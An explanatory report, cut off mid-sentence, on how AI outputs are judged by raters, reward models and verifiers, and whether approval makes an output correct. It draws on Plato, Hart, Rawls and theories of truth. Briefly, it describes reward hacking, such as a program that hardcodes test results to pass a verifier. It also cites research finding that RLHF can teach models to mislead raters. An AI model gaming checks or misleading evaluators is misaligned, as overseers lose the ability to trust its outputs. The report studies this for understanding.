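# What correctness means for AI outputs judged by raters, reward models or verifiers

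## How AI outputs are judged, and where the word "correct" enters

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers train and test them by judging what they write, which may be an answer, an argument, a program or a mathematical proof. The judge can be a person, a second model or a checking program. In this report, "evaluator" means any of these judges, and "verdict" means what the judge returns, whether an approval, a rejection, a score or a preference. Developers often label a favourable verdict "correct". Later training, published test scores and, in the end, the people who use the system then rely on that label.

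A verdict differs from the standard it should track, which might be truth, logical validity or the user's purpose in asking. The two are easy to confuse, probably because most evaluators track the standard fairly well most of the time.

### The kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Rater (a person) | A prompt and one or more outputs, sometimes with a source document and a time limit | A preference, a score, or approve/reject |
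| Reward model | A prompt and one output | A number |
| LLM judge | Instructions, a prompt, one or two outputs, perhaps a reference answer or a list of criteria | A grade or a preference, often with a short explanation |
| Answer checker | The final answer in an output, and a stored reference answer | Pass or fail |
| Test suite | A program, and inputs paired with expected results | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |
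| Proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Accept or reject |

Human raters came first, and the other methods in the table exist mainly because raters are expensive. RAND, the policy research institute, says the constraint on testing language models at scale is that expert human grading is expensive and slow.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score for a text. Developers train it on raters' past judgments. An LLM judge needs no such training, since it is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then name the better of two responses or declare a tie. Accuracy is one of six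 criteria, and the verdict doesn't show how much it counted.

Answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers are all called verifiers. They follow fixed rules, which makes them look more objective, but someone has to write those rules. Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that a verifier is ordinary software that must find the answer in a response, parse it, compare values, run tests and stop programs that hang, and that any of these steps can contain a bug. In proof checkers such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each formal proof.

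### Training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed for goals that nobody could write as a formula, such as a helpful tone. The recipe Lambert treats as standard goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on examples until it answers questions. They then have it write several outputs for the same prompt and ask raters to rank them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Each pair has one output labeled "chosen" ($y_c$) and one labeled "rejected" ($y_r$).

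The reward model $r$ learns from these pairs. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the chance that a rater would prefer the chosen output is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters, so no particular score means "correct".

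In the last stage the language model writes outputs to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The algorithm maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty that grows as the model in training, $\pi$, diverges from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

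Raters in this recipe record that one output is better than another, and nobody has to record that an output is correct. Lambert contrasts a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish, which can only be judged as better or worse, with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. The pipeline handles both prompts identically. So with factual prompts, the word "correct" enters when someone interprets "chosen" as "right". Some developers ask raters directly whether an answer is correct, in which case the word is in the data from the start.

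### Training on checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the word stands in the formula itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open training recipe that gave the method its name, replaces the reward model with a function $v$ of prompt and output:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive reward. Training then runs as a loop:

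1. Developers collect prompts, each with a reference answer or a test suite.
2. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt.
3. The verifier checks every response and returns 1 or 0 (taking $\alpha$ as 1). This is the step that records "correct".
4. The algorithm compares each response with its group and makes the better ones more likely.
5. The loop repeats, often on the same prompts.

For step 3, Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model writes out its additions and puts the total in a box. A short script extracts the boxed total and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77, without checking the additions. In a second example, the model writes a function for the Fibonacci numbers, which the verifier tests on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The model's function does compute the numbers, but a program that stored those three results and returned zero for every other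 input would earn the same reward.

Step 4 uses no other information. GRPO, a common version of the algorithm, sets the strength of each update by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two responses in a group of eight pass, those two each get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all pass or all fail, the group provides no learning signal. Since RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, a single wrong reference answer can count against the right answer every time.

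Papers are imprecise about what a reward of 1 means. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese model that made RLVR popular, states that "accuracy rewards evaluate whether the response is correct", then describes matching a boxed answer and running predefined test cases. Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, recalls that the method was first going to be called RL with Ground Truth rewards. That name suited mathematics, where a problem has one stored answer, better than code, where many programs can pass the same tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still calls the method "ground-truth verification", but warns that a model can find solutions that pass and "are not genuinely correct". In that warning, "correct" means more than passing the check, which is all the formula rewards.

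### Scores and trust

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare models, and most benchmarks score by the same kind of match. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, includes the instructions for its LLM judge. The judge receives a question, a "gold target" and a model's answer, and replies CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED. The instructions define these grades by how the answer relates to the gold target, so an answer that repeats a mistake in the target is graded CORRECT.

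Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how judges behave when the reference answer is false. They replaced stored reference answers with false ones. For one question, they changed the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. They counted a judge as accurate only if it passed answers that matched the false reference. Many judges marked such answers wrong when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. Lee and colleagues class this as a failure, and by the terms of the task it is one, but someone who wanted the true answer would want the judge to reject the false one.

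A user who reads that a model gets 90% of questions right doesn't see how the answers were graded. The figure measures how often a grader found that the model's answer agreed with a stored one. How well it reflects whether the model answered the questions correctly depends on the grader and the stored answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for public comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

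### Three rewards and one footbridge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, needed a notation that keeps these things apart, since they were testing whether training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They use three quantities:

- R* is what the designer truly wants the model to achieve, such as a right answer.
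- R-human is what raters say, typically one person working against the clock.
- R-train is the signal the training algorithm actually receives, for example a reward model's imitation of R-human.

In an invented example, a rater and a reward model both favour a wrong answer. A town council publishes a forty-page report on its closure of a footbridge in March. According to page 31, the council had voted to keep the bridge open under a weight limit, and closed it on the day its insurer withdrew cover. A language model is asked whether the reason for the closure was corrosion in the cables or loss of insurance. It picks corrosion, arguing that inspectors found corrosion in February, the report calls the finding serious, and the bridge shut three weeks later. A rater with three minutes searches the report for "corrosion", finds the inspection and approves the answer without reaching page 31. A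 reward model trained on approvals like this one gives the output a high score. An answer checker rejects it because the answer key has "loss of insurance".

R-human is then 1 and R-train is high, while R* is 0 if the key is right. In practice, R* also has to be measured, and according to Wen and colleagues it typically comes from expert evaluators who work without a time limit, often several together. In their own programming task, R* is 1 when a program passes all its unit tests, 34 on average, and R-train is 1 when it passes the two easiest. Both are test results, and the full set stands in for correctness because it is harder to pass.

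*QuALITY* (2021) describes how Pang, Parrish and colleagues made an answer key for questions about long documents. Writers read passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Three or five other readers, with no time limit, then answered each question and said whether it had a single best answer. The key is the majority vote of these readers and the writer, and it differed from the writer's own answer on about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

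Pang and colleagues also had three new readers answer 367 of the surviving questions. The majority of the new panel agreed with the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the hard questions, those that most people had got wrong in 45 seconds. The paper reports this agreement as human accuracy, which assumes that the new panel erred on the remaining 24 or so questions and the old one did not. That may well be true of most of them, but both panels consisted of careful people reading the same text, and we can't tell from the figures alone which panel was mistaken.

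The difficulty with the hurried rater recurs in a milder form with expert labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes expert "gold labels" and agreement between annotators as proxies that people treat as ground truth, and notes that the true value may be unknown or contested. Agreement is practical because anyone can compute it without knowing the answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. One of their cases is a much-used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Its makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who might eat them, but kept no record of which species these were. A classifier that learned to call such a mushroom poisonous would score as correct, though no one had established that the mushroom was poisonous. The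 example supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, because people constructed the label but whether a given mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on the dataset.

Sometimes the more careful judge is itself a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had human quality scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories in one benchmark. It tuned a strong model until the model's scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, then used that model to label the other 39. The paper concedes that it argues against this very practice, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

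### False positives and false negatives

With a target standard fixed, an evaluator can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an output that it approves and that fails the standard. A false negative is an output that meets the standard and that it rejects. Here are invented counts for 200 outputs:

| | Meets the standard | Fails the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 108 | 20 (false positives) | 128 |
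| Rejected | 12 (false negatives) | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator approves, which is 20 of 80, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, which is 12 of 120, or 10%. Someone who has an approved output will want to know the share of approved outputs that are bad, which is 20 of 128, or about 16%. People often confuse this share with the false positive rate.

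All of these figures depend on which outputs are counted as correct, and the evaluator cannot settle that. Ray writes A(c) for the verifier's acceptance of an output c and T(c) for its true correctness, so a false positive has A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. In Ray's experiments, T comes from labels that the designer attached to the test cases. Suppose someone rechecks the 20 false positives and finds that the answer key was wrong about ten of them. Those ten move from the incorrect column to the correct one, and the false positive rate drops from 25% to 14% (10 of 70), although the evaluator's verdicts are the same.

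An output can change columns because the key contains errors or because the designer wants something different. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observe that taking final-answer correctness as the standard is "already a choice". If the standard also requires sound reasoning, a right answer reached by a bad argument becomes a false positive.

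That choice matters for the footbridge example because the output contains an argument as well as an answer. The answer key matters too. Suppose five readers made it with no time limit. Three chose loss of insurance, and two chose corrosion, reasoning that the insurer withdrew because of the inspection. Calling the rater's approval a false positive means siding with the three. Is the output correct, and is that settled by the rater who approved it, the majority of the five readers, or the council's actual reasons?

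## Does approval make an output correct, or only indicate that it is?

Someone who defends the footbridge answer by saying "it's correct, the rater approved it" could mean three different things.

On the constitutive reading, the rater's approval made corrosion the correct answer, so the rater could not have been wrong. On the evidential reading, the answer was right or wrong before the rater saw it, depending on why the council closed the bridge. The approval is a sign of correctness, but in this case a misleading one. On the specification-relative reading, "correct" means "meets the stated requirement". If the requirement is to match the answer key, corrosion fails, and it would still fail if the key were wrong and the council had closed the bridge because of corrosion.

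You can tell which reading someone has in mind by what they would count as a mistaken approval. No approval can be mistaken under the constitutive reading, but under the evidential reading this one was, as page 31 of the report shows. Under the specification-relative reading, things can go wrong in two ways. An evaluator can misapply the requirement, for instance by parsing the wrong line of an output, or the requirement itself can be bad. For example, a program can pass a careless test suite, and a proof can establish a formal statement that isn't quite the intended theorem.

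### The Euthyphro question

Plato raised the same question about the gods' approval in his dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so one act could please Zeus and displease Cronus, and would then be both holy and unholy. Similarly, if approval makes an output correct, an output that two raters disagree about would be both correct and incorrect. Euthyphro then revises his definition to what all the gods love, which leaves it unclear how to classify acts they disagree about.

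Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says that they love it because it is holy. That answer costs him his definition:

1. The gods love what is holy because it is holy.
2. What is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it.
3. If "holy" and "dear to the gods" were the same thing, we could swap one for the other in line 1. The gods would then love what is dear to them because it is dear to them.
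4. That reverses line 2, where the loving comes first. So the two are not the same thing.

Socrates concludes that being loved by the gods is something that happens to holy things, and that Euthyphro hasn't told him what holiness is. This holds even if the gods love all holy things and nothing else. For the same reason, if an evaluator approved every correct output and no others, we couldn't tell from this agreement alone whether the evaluator was recognising correctness or determining it.

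A more stubborn Euthyphro could reject line 1 and insist that the gods' love comes first, so the argument wouldn't persuade him. But he would then have to accept that the gods can't love an act for its holiness, since it isn't holy until they love it. A rater who took the same position about approval couldn't explain an approval by saying that the answer was right. Raters of factual answers do explain their approvals that way, and the hurried rater in the footbridge example would have pointed to the February inspection.

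### A final ruling can still be wrong

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examines a similar claim, that the law is simply what the courts say it is. He compares a court to the scorer in a game. Without a scorer, players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer and make the scorer's rulings final, whatever the scorer announces counts as the score. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

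Hart then imagines a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. People might enjoy it, but it would be a different game. A cricket player who calls out the score is unofficially applying the same rule that the scorer applies officially, whereas a player of scorer's discretion can only be predicting what the scorer will say.

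By this test a reward model is a predictor in either game, because developers train it to reproduce raters' preferences. Which game the raters are playing depends on what the developer asked them to do. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses an example from Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, in which a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take either the five most experienced men on patrol or any five. The sergeant can pick the wrong men only under the first order, even if people say he has discretion under both and no other officer reviews his choice. Similarly, a rater can choose wrongly when asked "Which answer is more accurate?" but not when asked "Which answer do you like better?", although the rater replies to both with one click that nobody checks.

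In cricket, a score can be final while people still dispute whether it is correct. After the 2019 World Cup final, people argued over whether the umpires had misapplied Law 19.8, which covers extra runs that follow a fielder's throw. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Further clarification required to the laws of cricket* (2019) finds the law poorly worded, but finds it perfectly clear that the losing side, New Zealand, had no right to appeal, because the umpires had agreed the score. People kept arguing anyway, which would have made no sense if the umpires' agreement were all that made a score correct.

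Some cricket rulings also depend on the umpire's state of mind. Lenta and Beck (2006) explain in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* that an umpire may give a batsman out only when certain that he is out. They discuss a puzzle in which the ball hits the batsman's leg in front of the stumps and a fielder then catches it. The batsman is out caught if the ball touched the bat first, and out leg before wicket if it didn't. The umpire is certain that one of these things happened, but not which, and the laws don't allow a ruling of "one or the other", so the batsman stays in. This is about as close as cricket comes to scorer's discretion, but the umpire can still break the rule by giving someone out while in doubt. Lenta and Beck also note that the laws require a ruling of not out when the fielding side fails to appeal, even if the batsman is "in fact" out.

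In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan argues that Hart's separation of finality from infallibility leads to a contradiction. If a final ruling can be legally incorrect and yet binding, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. This looks less paradoxical once we see that the first "correct" describes obeying the ruling and the second describes the ruling itself.

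*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on how judges' decisions work as speech, argues that a judge who finds someone guilty does two things. The judge declares the person guilty in the dispute between the parties, which makes the person officially guilty. The judge also asserts that the law and the facts support this, and has to defend that assertion against anyone who doubts it. The declaration can stand even if the assertion is false.

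Kristan (2018), in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, prefers to say that final decisions can't be legally mistaken. On this view, critics are challenging the presupposition of judging that decisions agree with the authoritative legal sources, so they can still appeal to something other than the decision.

A training label can be final in Hart's sense and still be wrong. When a verifier returns 1, the algorithm updates the model as though the output were correct, and later discoveries about the output don't change that update. Hart adds that a game survives occasional bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players go along with them, the players have switched to scorer's discretion. A developer who keeps training with a checker after learning that it passes bad answers seems to have made a similar switch.

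### Procedures with and without an independent standard

The political philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether anything outside them determines the right result. Notes from the University of Arkansas quote his definitions. In perfect procedural justice, an independent criterion defines the right outcome, and a procedure is sure to produce it. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent criterion, but no feasible procedure always meets it. Pure procedural justice has no independent criterion, and any outcome is right if people followed the procedure properly.

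The University of Groningen's *Rawls on procedures* illustrates perfect procedures with dividing a cake using a good scale, and imperfect ones with criminal trials, which sometimes convict the innocent. A fair lottery is a pure procedure, since whoever holds the drawn ticket is the right winner. *Procedural justice*, an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of Rawls's thought, says, in terms that recall Plato, that a pure procedure confers justice on its outcomes, while in the other cases we judge the procedure by its outcomes.

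The constitutive reading treats rating as a pure procedure, meaning that whatever result it produces is correct. People who design rating schemes don't usually behave as if that were so. Pang and colleagues, for example, checked the QuALITY answer key against a new panel, which would have been pointless if the first panel's votes had made the answers correct. They were treating their procedure as an imperfect one, which can produce wrong answers.

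Even a procedure with no independent standard for its outcomes has to be carried out correctly. If someone draws two tickets by accident and reads out the wrong one, the announced winner isn't the right winner.

### Judgments that settle the facts

Crispin Wright, a philosopher who has written widely on truth and objectivity, turned Plato's question into a test. It is for concepts that might be response-dependent, meaning that people's responses determine what the concept applies to. The University of Notre Dame's *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) offers "humorous", "fashionable" and "nauseating" as plausible examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* takes the test through step by step. It starts from this formula, where $C$ stands for good conditions for judging, $F$ for a quality and $S$ for a person:

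$$C \rightarrow (x \text{ is } F \leftrightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

In words, under good conditions a thing has the quality exactly when the person judges that it does. Wright calls judgments "extension-determining" if they settle which things are $F$, and "extension-tracking" if they only detect it. The formula alone fits both, so Wright adds four requirements for the determining kind:

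1. Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true just by thinking about it.
2. $C$ lists real conditions, such as good light and normal eyesight, and not "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. $C$ doesn't presuppose facts about which things are $F$.
4. Nothing else explains equally well why the first three requirements hold.

Wright thinks that "red" passes. Good conditions are roughly an attentive person with normal sight looking at a surface in ordinary outdoor light, and we can arrange them without already knowing the colour. "Square" fails because judging a shape by eye means looking from several sides, which helps only if the shape stays the same meanwhile, and that already presupposes a shape. A worse difficulty is that we can measure the sides and angles. We learn from experience that careful looking usually agrees with the ruler, and when they disagree we trust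 the ruler.

On Wright's view, moral verdicts fail as well. A good judge of whether a remark was culpably insensitive needs sound moral principles, and saying which principles are sound takes moral facts for granted. I expect a verdict on a medical summary to fail for much the same reason, because the conditions for judging it well would have to include a reader who knows which facts matter.

Two details of the test are useful for thinking about raters. First, passing it doesn't make every judgment right. A colour-blind person's verdict doesn't determine whether something is red, and neither does a verdict given in a dark room. Second, a judgment can be free of error without making anything true. People's judgments about their own pain meet the first three requirements but not the fourth, because the pain is already there and the person just feels it.

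The philosopher Mark Johnston raised an objection much like Socrates' argument. It can be true that John believes an apple is red because it is red. If "is red" is equivalent to "is something that people in good conditions believe to be red", we should be able to swap one for the other. But then John believes the apple is red because people in good conditions, including John, believe it is, which is not the kind of explanation we started with. According to the University of Notre Dame's notes, the objection is convincing if equivalent statements are interchangeable inside causal explanations, which the notes describe as plausible. If Johnston is right, very few concepts are response-dependent. "Nauseating" may still be one, because "it nauseates me because it's nauseating" explains little in the first place.

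### The argument that the verdict is the standard

So far the constitutive reading looks suited to a small class of cases. There is, however, a tempting argument for applying it to everything:

1. We have no access to the target standard except through verdicts.
2. A standard to which we have no other access does no work.
3. So the verdict is the standard.

The first premise is partly right. Whoever checks a rater against an answer key relies on the people who made the key, and whoever checks the key relies on more people. Even the R* of Wen and colleagues usually comes from experts' verdicts. But relying on verdicts doesn't mean relying on one particular verdict. The footbridge rater could read page 31 and withdraw the approval. In QuALITY, other readers sometimes outvoted the question's writer. Raters can correct themselves and each other because they base their verdicts on something they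 share, in these cases a document. Someone does have to read the document, but we also know a mountain's height only through surveyors' verdicts, and few people conclude that the surveyors decide how high it is.

The second premise is true of the training algorithm, which uses only a number and not the council's reasons, but it is false of the people involved in training. A developer who writes guidelines telling raters to check claims against the source has a standard in mind that the raters' unguided verdicts might not meet. A rater who switches from corrosion to insurance after reading page 31 says that the first verdict was wrong, not that their preference changed. If the two verdicts weren't attempts to meet the same standard, the second would replace the first without correcting it.

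A defender of the argument could say that guidelines only describe what the employer will pay for, and that criticism is a way to put pressure on colleagues. That coherently describes a workplace where everybody is playing scorer's discretion, but it doesn't explain why reading page 31 should change anybody's verdict. The defender could also appeal to the verdicts raters would give after unlimited reflection, instead of their actual ones, which brings in theories of truth. Either way, a rater's approval after three minutes no longer determines what is correct.

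Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because we could equally conclude that there is no standard and that "correct" has dropped out of use. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point about an imaginary diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The diarist can go only by the impression that this is the same sensation again. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* uses, whatever is going to seem correct to the diarist is correct, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'correct'". *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* quotes an older translation, in which the diarist has "no criterion of correctness".

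The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Wittgenstein's worry about the diarist concerns meaning, although people often take it to be about unreliable memory. To assert something, a person needs words that get their meaning from something other than what makes the assertion true. If "correct" means "approved by me", then "I approve only correct outputs" means "I approve only outputs I approve". Raters are better placed than the diarist because they share a language, a source document and usually a set of guidelines. They would be in the diarist's position only if they insisted that their approval couldn't be wrong.

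Wittgenstein also imagines someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that what it says is true. Scoring an output a second time with the same reward model is a similarly weak check, because the second score isn't independent of the first.

### Five approved outputs

The table shows what an approval comes to for five kinds of output under each reading.

| Output | Constitutive | Evidential | Specification-relative |
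|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | The product is whatever the rater passes | A sign that the arithmetic is right | It matches the stored answer |
| A medical summary | It is accurate because a doctor signed it | A sign that it agrees with the patient's record and omits nothing important | It fills in every field of the template |
| A program with a test suite | It works because it passed | A sign that it will work on other inputs | It gives the expected results on the listed inputs |
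| A move in a game | It is good because the judge approved it | A sign that it helps the player win | It is legal |
| A poem for one user | It is good because the user approved it | A sign that the user enjoys it | It has the fourteen lines requested |

The constitutive reading, on which approval makes an output correct, fails for arithmetic. If an output gives 17 × 24 as 398 and a rater approves it, the product is still 408. Socrates observes in the *Euthyphro* that people who disagree about numbers don't become enemies, because they can do the arithmetic. The specification-relative reading, on which an output is correct if it matches the stored answer, depends on that answer being right. If someone typed 480 instead of 408, every model that multiplies correctly will fail.

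The medical summary is mostly like the sum. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the summary reads "no known allergies", the summary is wrong even if a busy doctor has signed it and the template's allergies field is filled in. Some of the summary does depend on the reader. A surgeon and a family doctor may want different things at the top, and if a surgeon says "this is the order I want", that nearly settles the order, but it doesn't affect whether the allergy entry is correct.

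For a program, it is natural to read "correct" as relative to a specification, because people who call code correct often mean that it passes its tests. For example, a function that identifies leap years might be tested on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that checks only whether the year divides by four passes all three tests, so it is correct relative to that suite, but it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. If someone who believes that 2100 is a leap year adds a test for it, the faulty program still passes the suite, while a program that handles 2100 properly fails. Calling a program "correct" without naming the suite would hide both the error in the program and the error in the test.

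Whether approval makes a move in a game correct depends on the game's rules. In chess, the rules determine whether a move is legal, but whether it is good depends on how the opponent can reply. A commentator's praise is therefore only evidence that the move is good, and a strong opponent may prove the commentator wrong. In a party game where the host awards a point for a caption, the host's choice settles who gets the point. A guest can still complain that the host chose badly if the rules require the host to reward the funniest caption, but has no grounds for complaint if the rules only require the host to pick a winner.

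The constitutive reading, on which approval makes an output correct, is strongest for matters of taste, such as a poem. Suppose a user asks for a poem about an old dog, to read alone and for pleasure, and likes the result. Critics may call it sentimental without showing that the user was mistaken. Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* describes a 1956 lecture in which Hart remarks that someone who takes a martini instead of a sherry as a matter of taste isn't exercising discretion, because discretion is a choice that one can defend as wise or sound. A matter of taste needs no such defence. If the user stops liking the poem next month, their taste will have changed, but their earlier approval won't have been an error.

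Even so, the user's approval can be mistaken. Suppose the user skims the last line, takes it for a joke, and approves the poem for its funny ending. On a second reading, the user sees that the line is solemn and dislikes it. Or suppose the user reads carefully, dislikes the poem, and presses the wrong button. In both cases the user would be right to call the approval a mistake. The user's enjoyment of the actual text makes the poem a success, and the click is a report of that enjoyment, usually a very good one. Similarly, people are nearly always right when they judge that they are in pain, but the pain comes before the judgment.

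The user's authority doesn't pass to anyone else, either. In RLHF, hired raters often judge outputs that the developer intends for other people. A rater who approves the dog poem on the user's behalf is estimating whether the user would like it, so the approval is only evidence, even though the question is purely one of taste.

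## What theories of truth say about standards tied to an evaluator

Someone who wants to tie correctness to an evaluator can replace the hurried rater with one who has every document and unlimited time. Several theories of truth work roughly like this, while others leave evaluators out. For each theory, we can ask whether "true" could mean "approved by evaluator E" and, if so, who E would have to be.

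### Correspondence, deflation and coherence

On the correspondence theory, which Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore defended early in the twentieth century, a proposition is true because of how it relates to facts in an independent world. Wright (1998), in *Truth*, supports a modest version with the example of a coffee cup. If someone puts the cup on the desk, the proposition that there is no cup on the desk becomes false, so its truth depends on something besides the proposition. The example also shows that truth differs from approval, because someone can move the cup without any evaluator changing a verdict. The only exceptions are statements about evaluators, such as "the rater approved corrosion".

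Deflationary theorists deny that truth has a hidden nature for philosophers to discover. They hold that a simple schema covers nearly everything worth saying about it:

$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, pairs this with a version for propositions: it is true that p if and only if p. So "the council closed the bridge because of corrosion" is true if and only if the council closed the bridge because of corrosion, a condition that doesn't mention a rater. On this view, we need the word "true" mainly to endorse claims without repeating them, as in "almost everything the chancellor says is true".

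Since endorsing is a kind of approving, deflationism can look like a theory on which truth is approval. An argument that Wright derives from the schema shows that it isn't:

1. It is true that p if and only if p.
2. Put "not p" for "p": it is true that not p if and only if not p.
3. Negate both sides of line 1: it is not true that p if and only if not p.
4. From lines 2 and 3: "p" is not true exactly when "not p" is true.

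If "true" means "approved by E", line 4 implies that whenever E doesn't approve a statement, E approves its denial. But a rater who hasn't opened the report approves neither "the council met on a Tuesday" nor "the council didn't meet on a Tuesday".

The philosopher Ian Rumfitt suggested treating "not true" as a positive rejection, a verdict most evaluators can give. Wright answers that the trouble returns if we negate both sides of line 4. The result is that E fails to reject p exactly when E rejects not p, which is also wrong for anyone with no opinion. An evaluator that approved exactly one of every statement and its denial would satisfy line 4, but line 1 would still require it to be right about the bridge.

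Coherence theorists hold that a proposition is true if it belongs to a suitably coherent system of propositions. Russell objected with the example of Bishop Stubbs, who died of natural causes. A good novel in which the bishop was hanged for murder could be as coherent as the truth. The corrosion answer is coherent in the same way, because the February inspection, the word "serious" and the closure three weeks later fit together well. That is presumably why the rater believed it.

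A coherence theorist could rule out novels by requiring that the system include what some evaluator E actually approves, but this relies on a fact about E that coherence can't supply. Wright points out that any coherent system can include the claim that people believe that very system, so a novel could have a last chapter in which E approves the novel. Even if other truths depended on E's approvals, truths about what E approved could not. A coherence theorist can also reply that truth is relative to a system, but that gives up the idea of a single right answer about the bridge.

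### From actual approval to ideal approval

Epistemic theories define truth in terms of evidence, justification or belief, so they are the theories we would most expect to equate truth with an evaluator's approval. Verificationists, for example, hold that every meaningful statement, and so every truth, is verifiable. But a statement can be verifiable even if nobody has verified it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Peirce had in mind cases like the speed of light, which astronomers and laboratory physicists measured by different methods, and their results moved closer together as each method improved. He adds that even if everyone accepted an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts, it still wouldn't be the opinion that enough investigation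 would produce. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Peirce allows that truth may consist in satisfaction, but says "it cannot be any actual satisfaction".

Other pragmatists came closer to tying truth to actual approval. William James wrote that an idea "becomes true, is made true by events", meaning that it becomes true as people verify it. John Dewey held that claims are neither true nor false until someone tests them. Richard Rorty, a century after Peirce, described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". Of the well-known theories, these come closest to the constitutive reading, but none of them lets a single verdict make a claim true. James added the qualification "in the long run and on the whole". Dewey required controlled inquiry by the best available technique, which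 would exclude searching a forty-page report for one word. Rorty admitted that his phrase was provocative, and elsewhere accepted that a justified statement might not be true.

In 1981, Hilary Putnam proposed that a statement is true if it would be justified under "epistemically ideal conditions", which are as unattainable as a frictionless surface (quoted in Wright, *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, 2000). On this view, a statement can be true even if nobody can justify it at present, but its truth still depends on whether someone in ideal conditions could. Putnam later explained that the conditions vary with the topic. For example, to judge whether there is a chair in the study, it is enough to be in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head.

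According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Michael Dummett's anti-realism is the view that any truth is verifiable. He modelled it on intuitionism in mathematics, which holds that a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. The proof need not be in any particular formal system, so a true statement that is unprovable in one system is not a counterexample. Wright (2012), in *Replies*, describes how Dummett turned this into a general question about meaning by asking whether we understand a statement by knowing what would make it true or what would prove it. If truth requires proof or evidence, we can't assume that every statement is either true or false, because we have no guarantee that every statement can be shown to be one or the other.

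Crispin Wright's own candidate is superassertibility. A proposition is superassertible if someone could investigate it, in the world as it is, and reach a state of information that justifies accepting it, with the justification surviving however much more relevant information came in. In symbols, where $J \geq I$ means that $J$ adds to or improves on the information in $I$:

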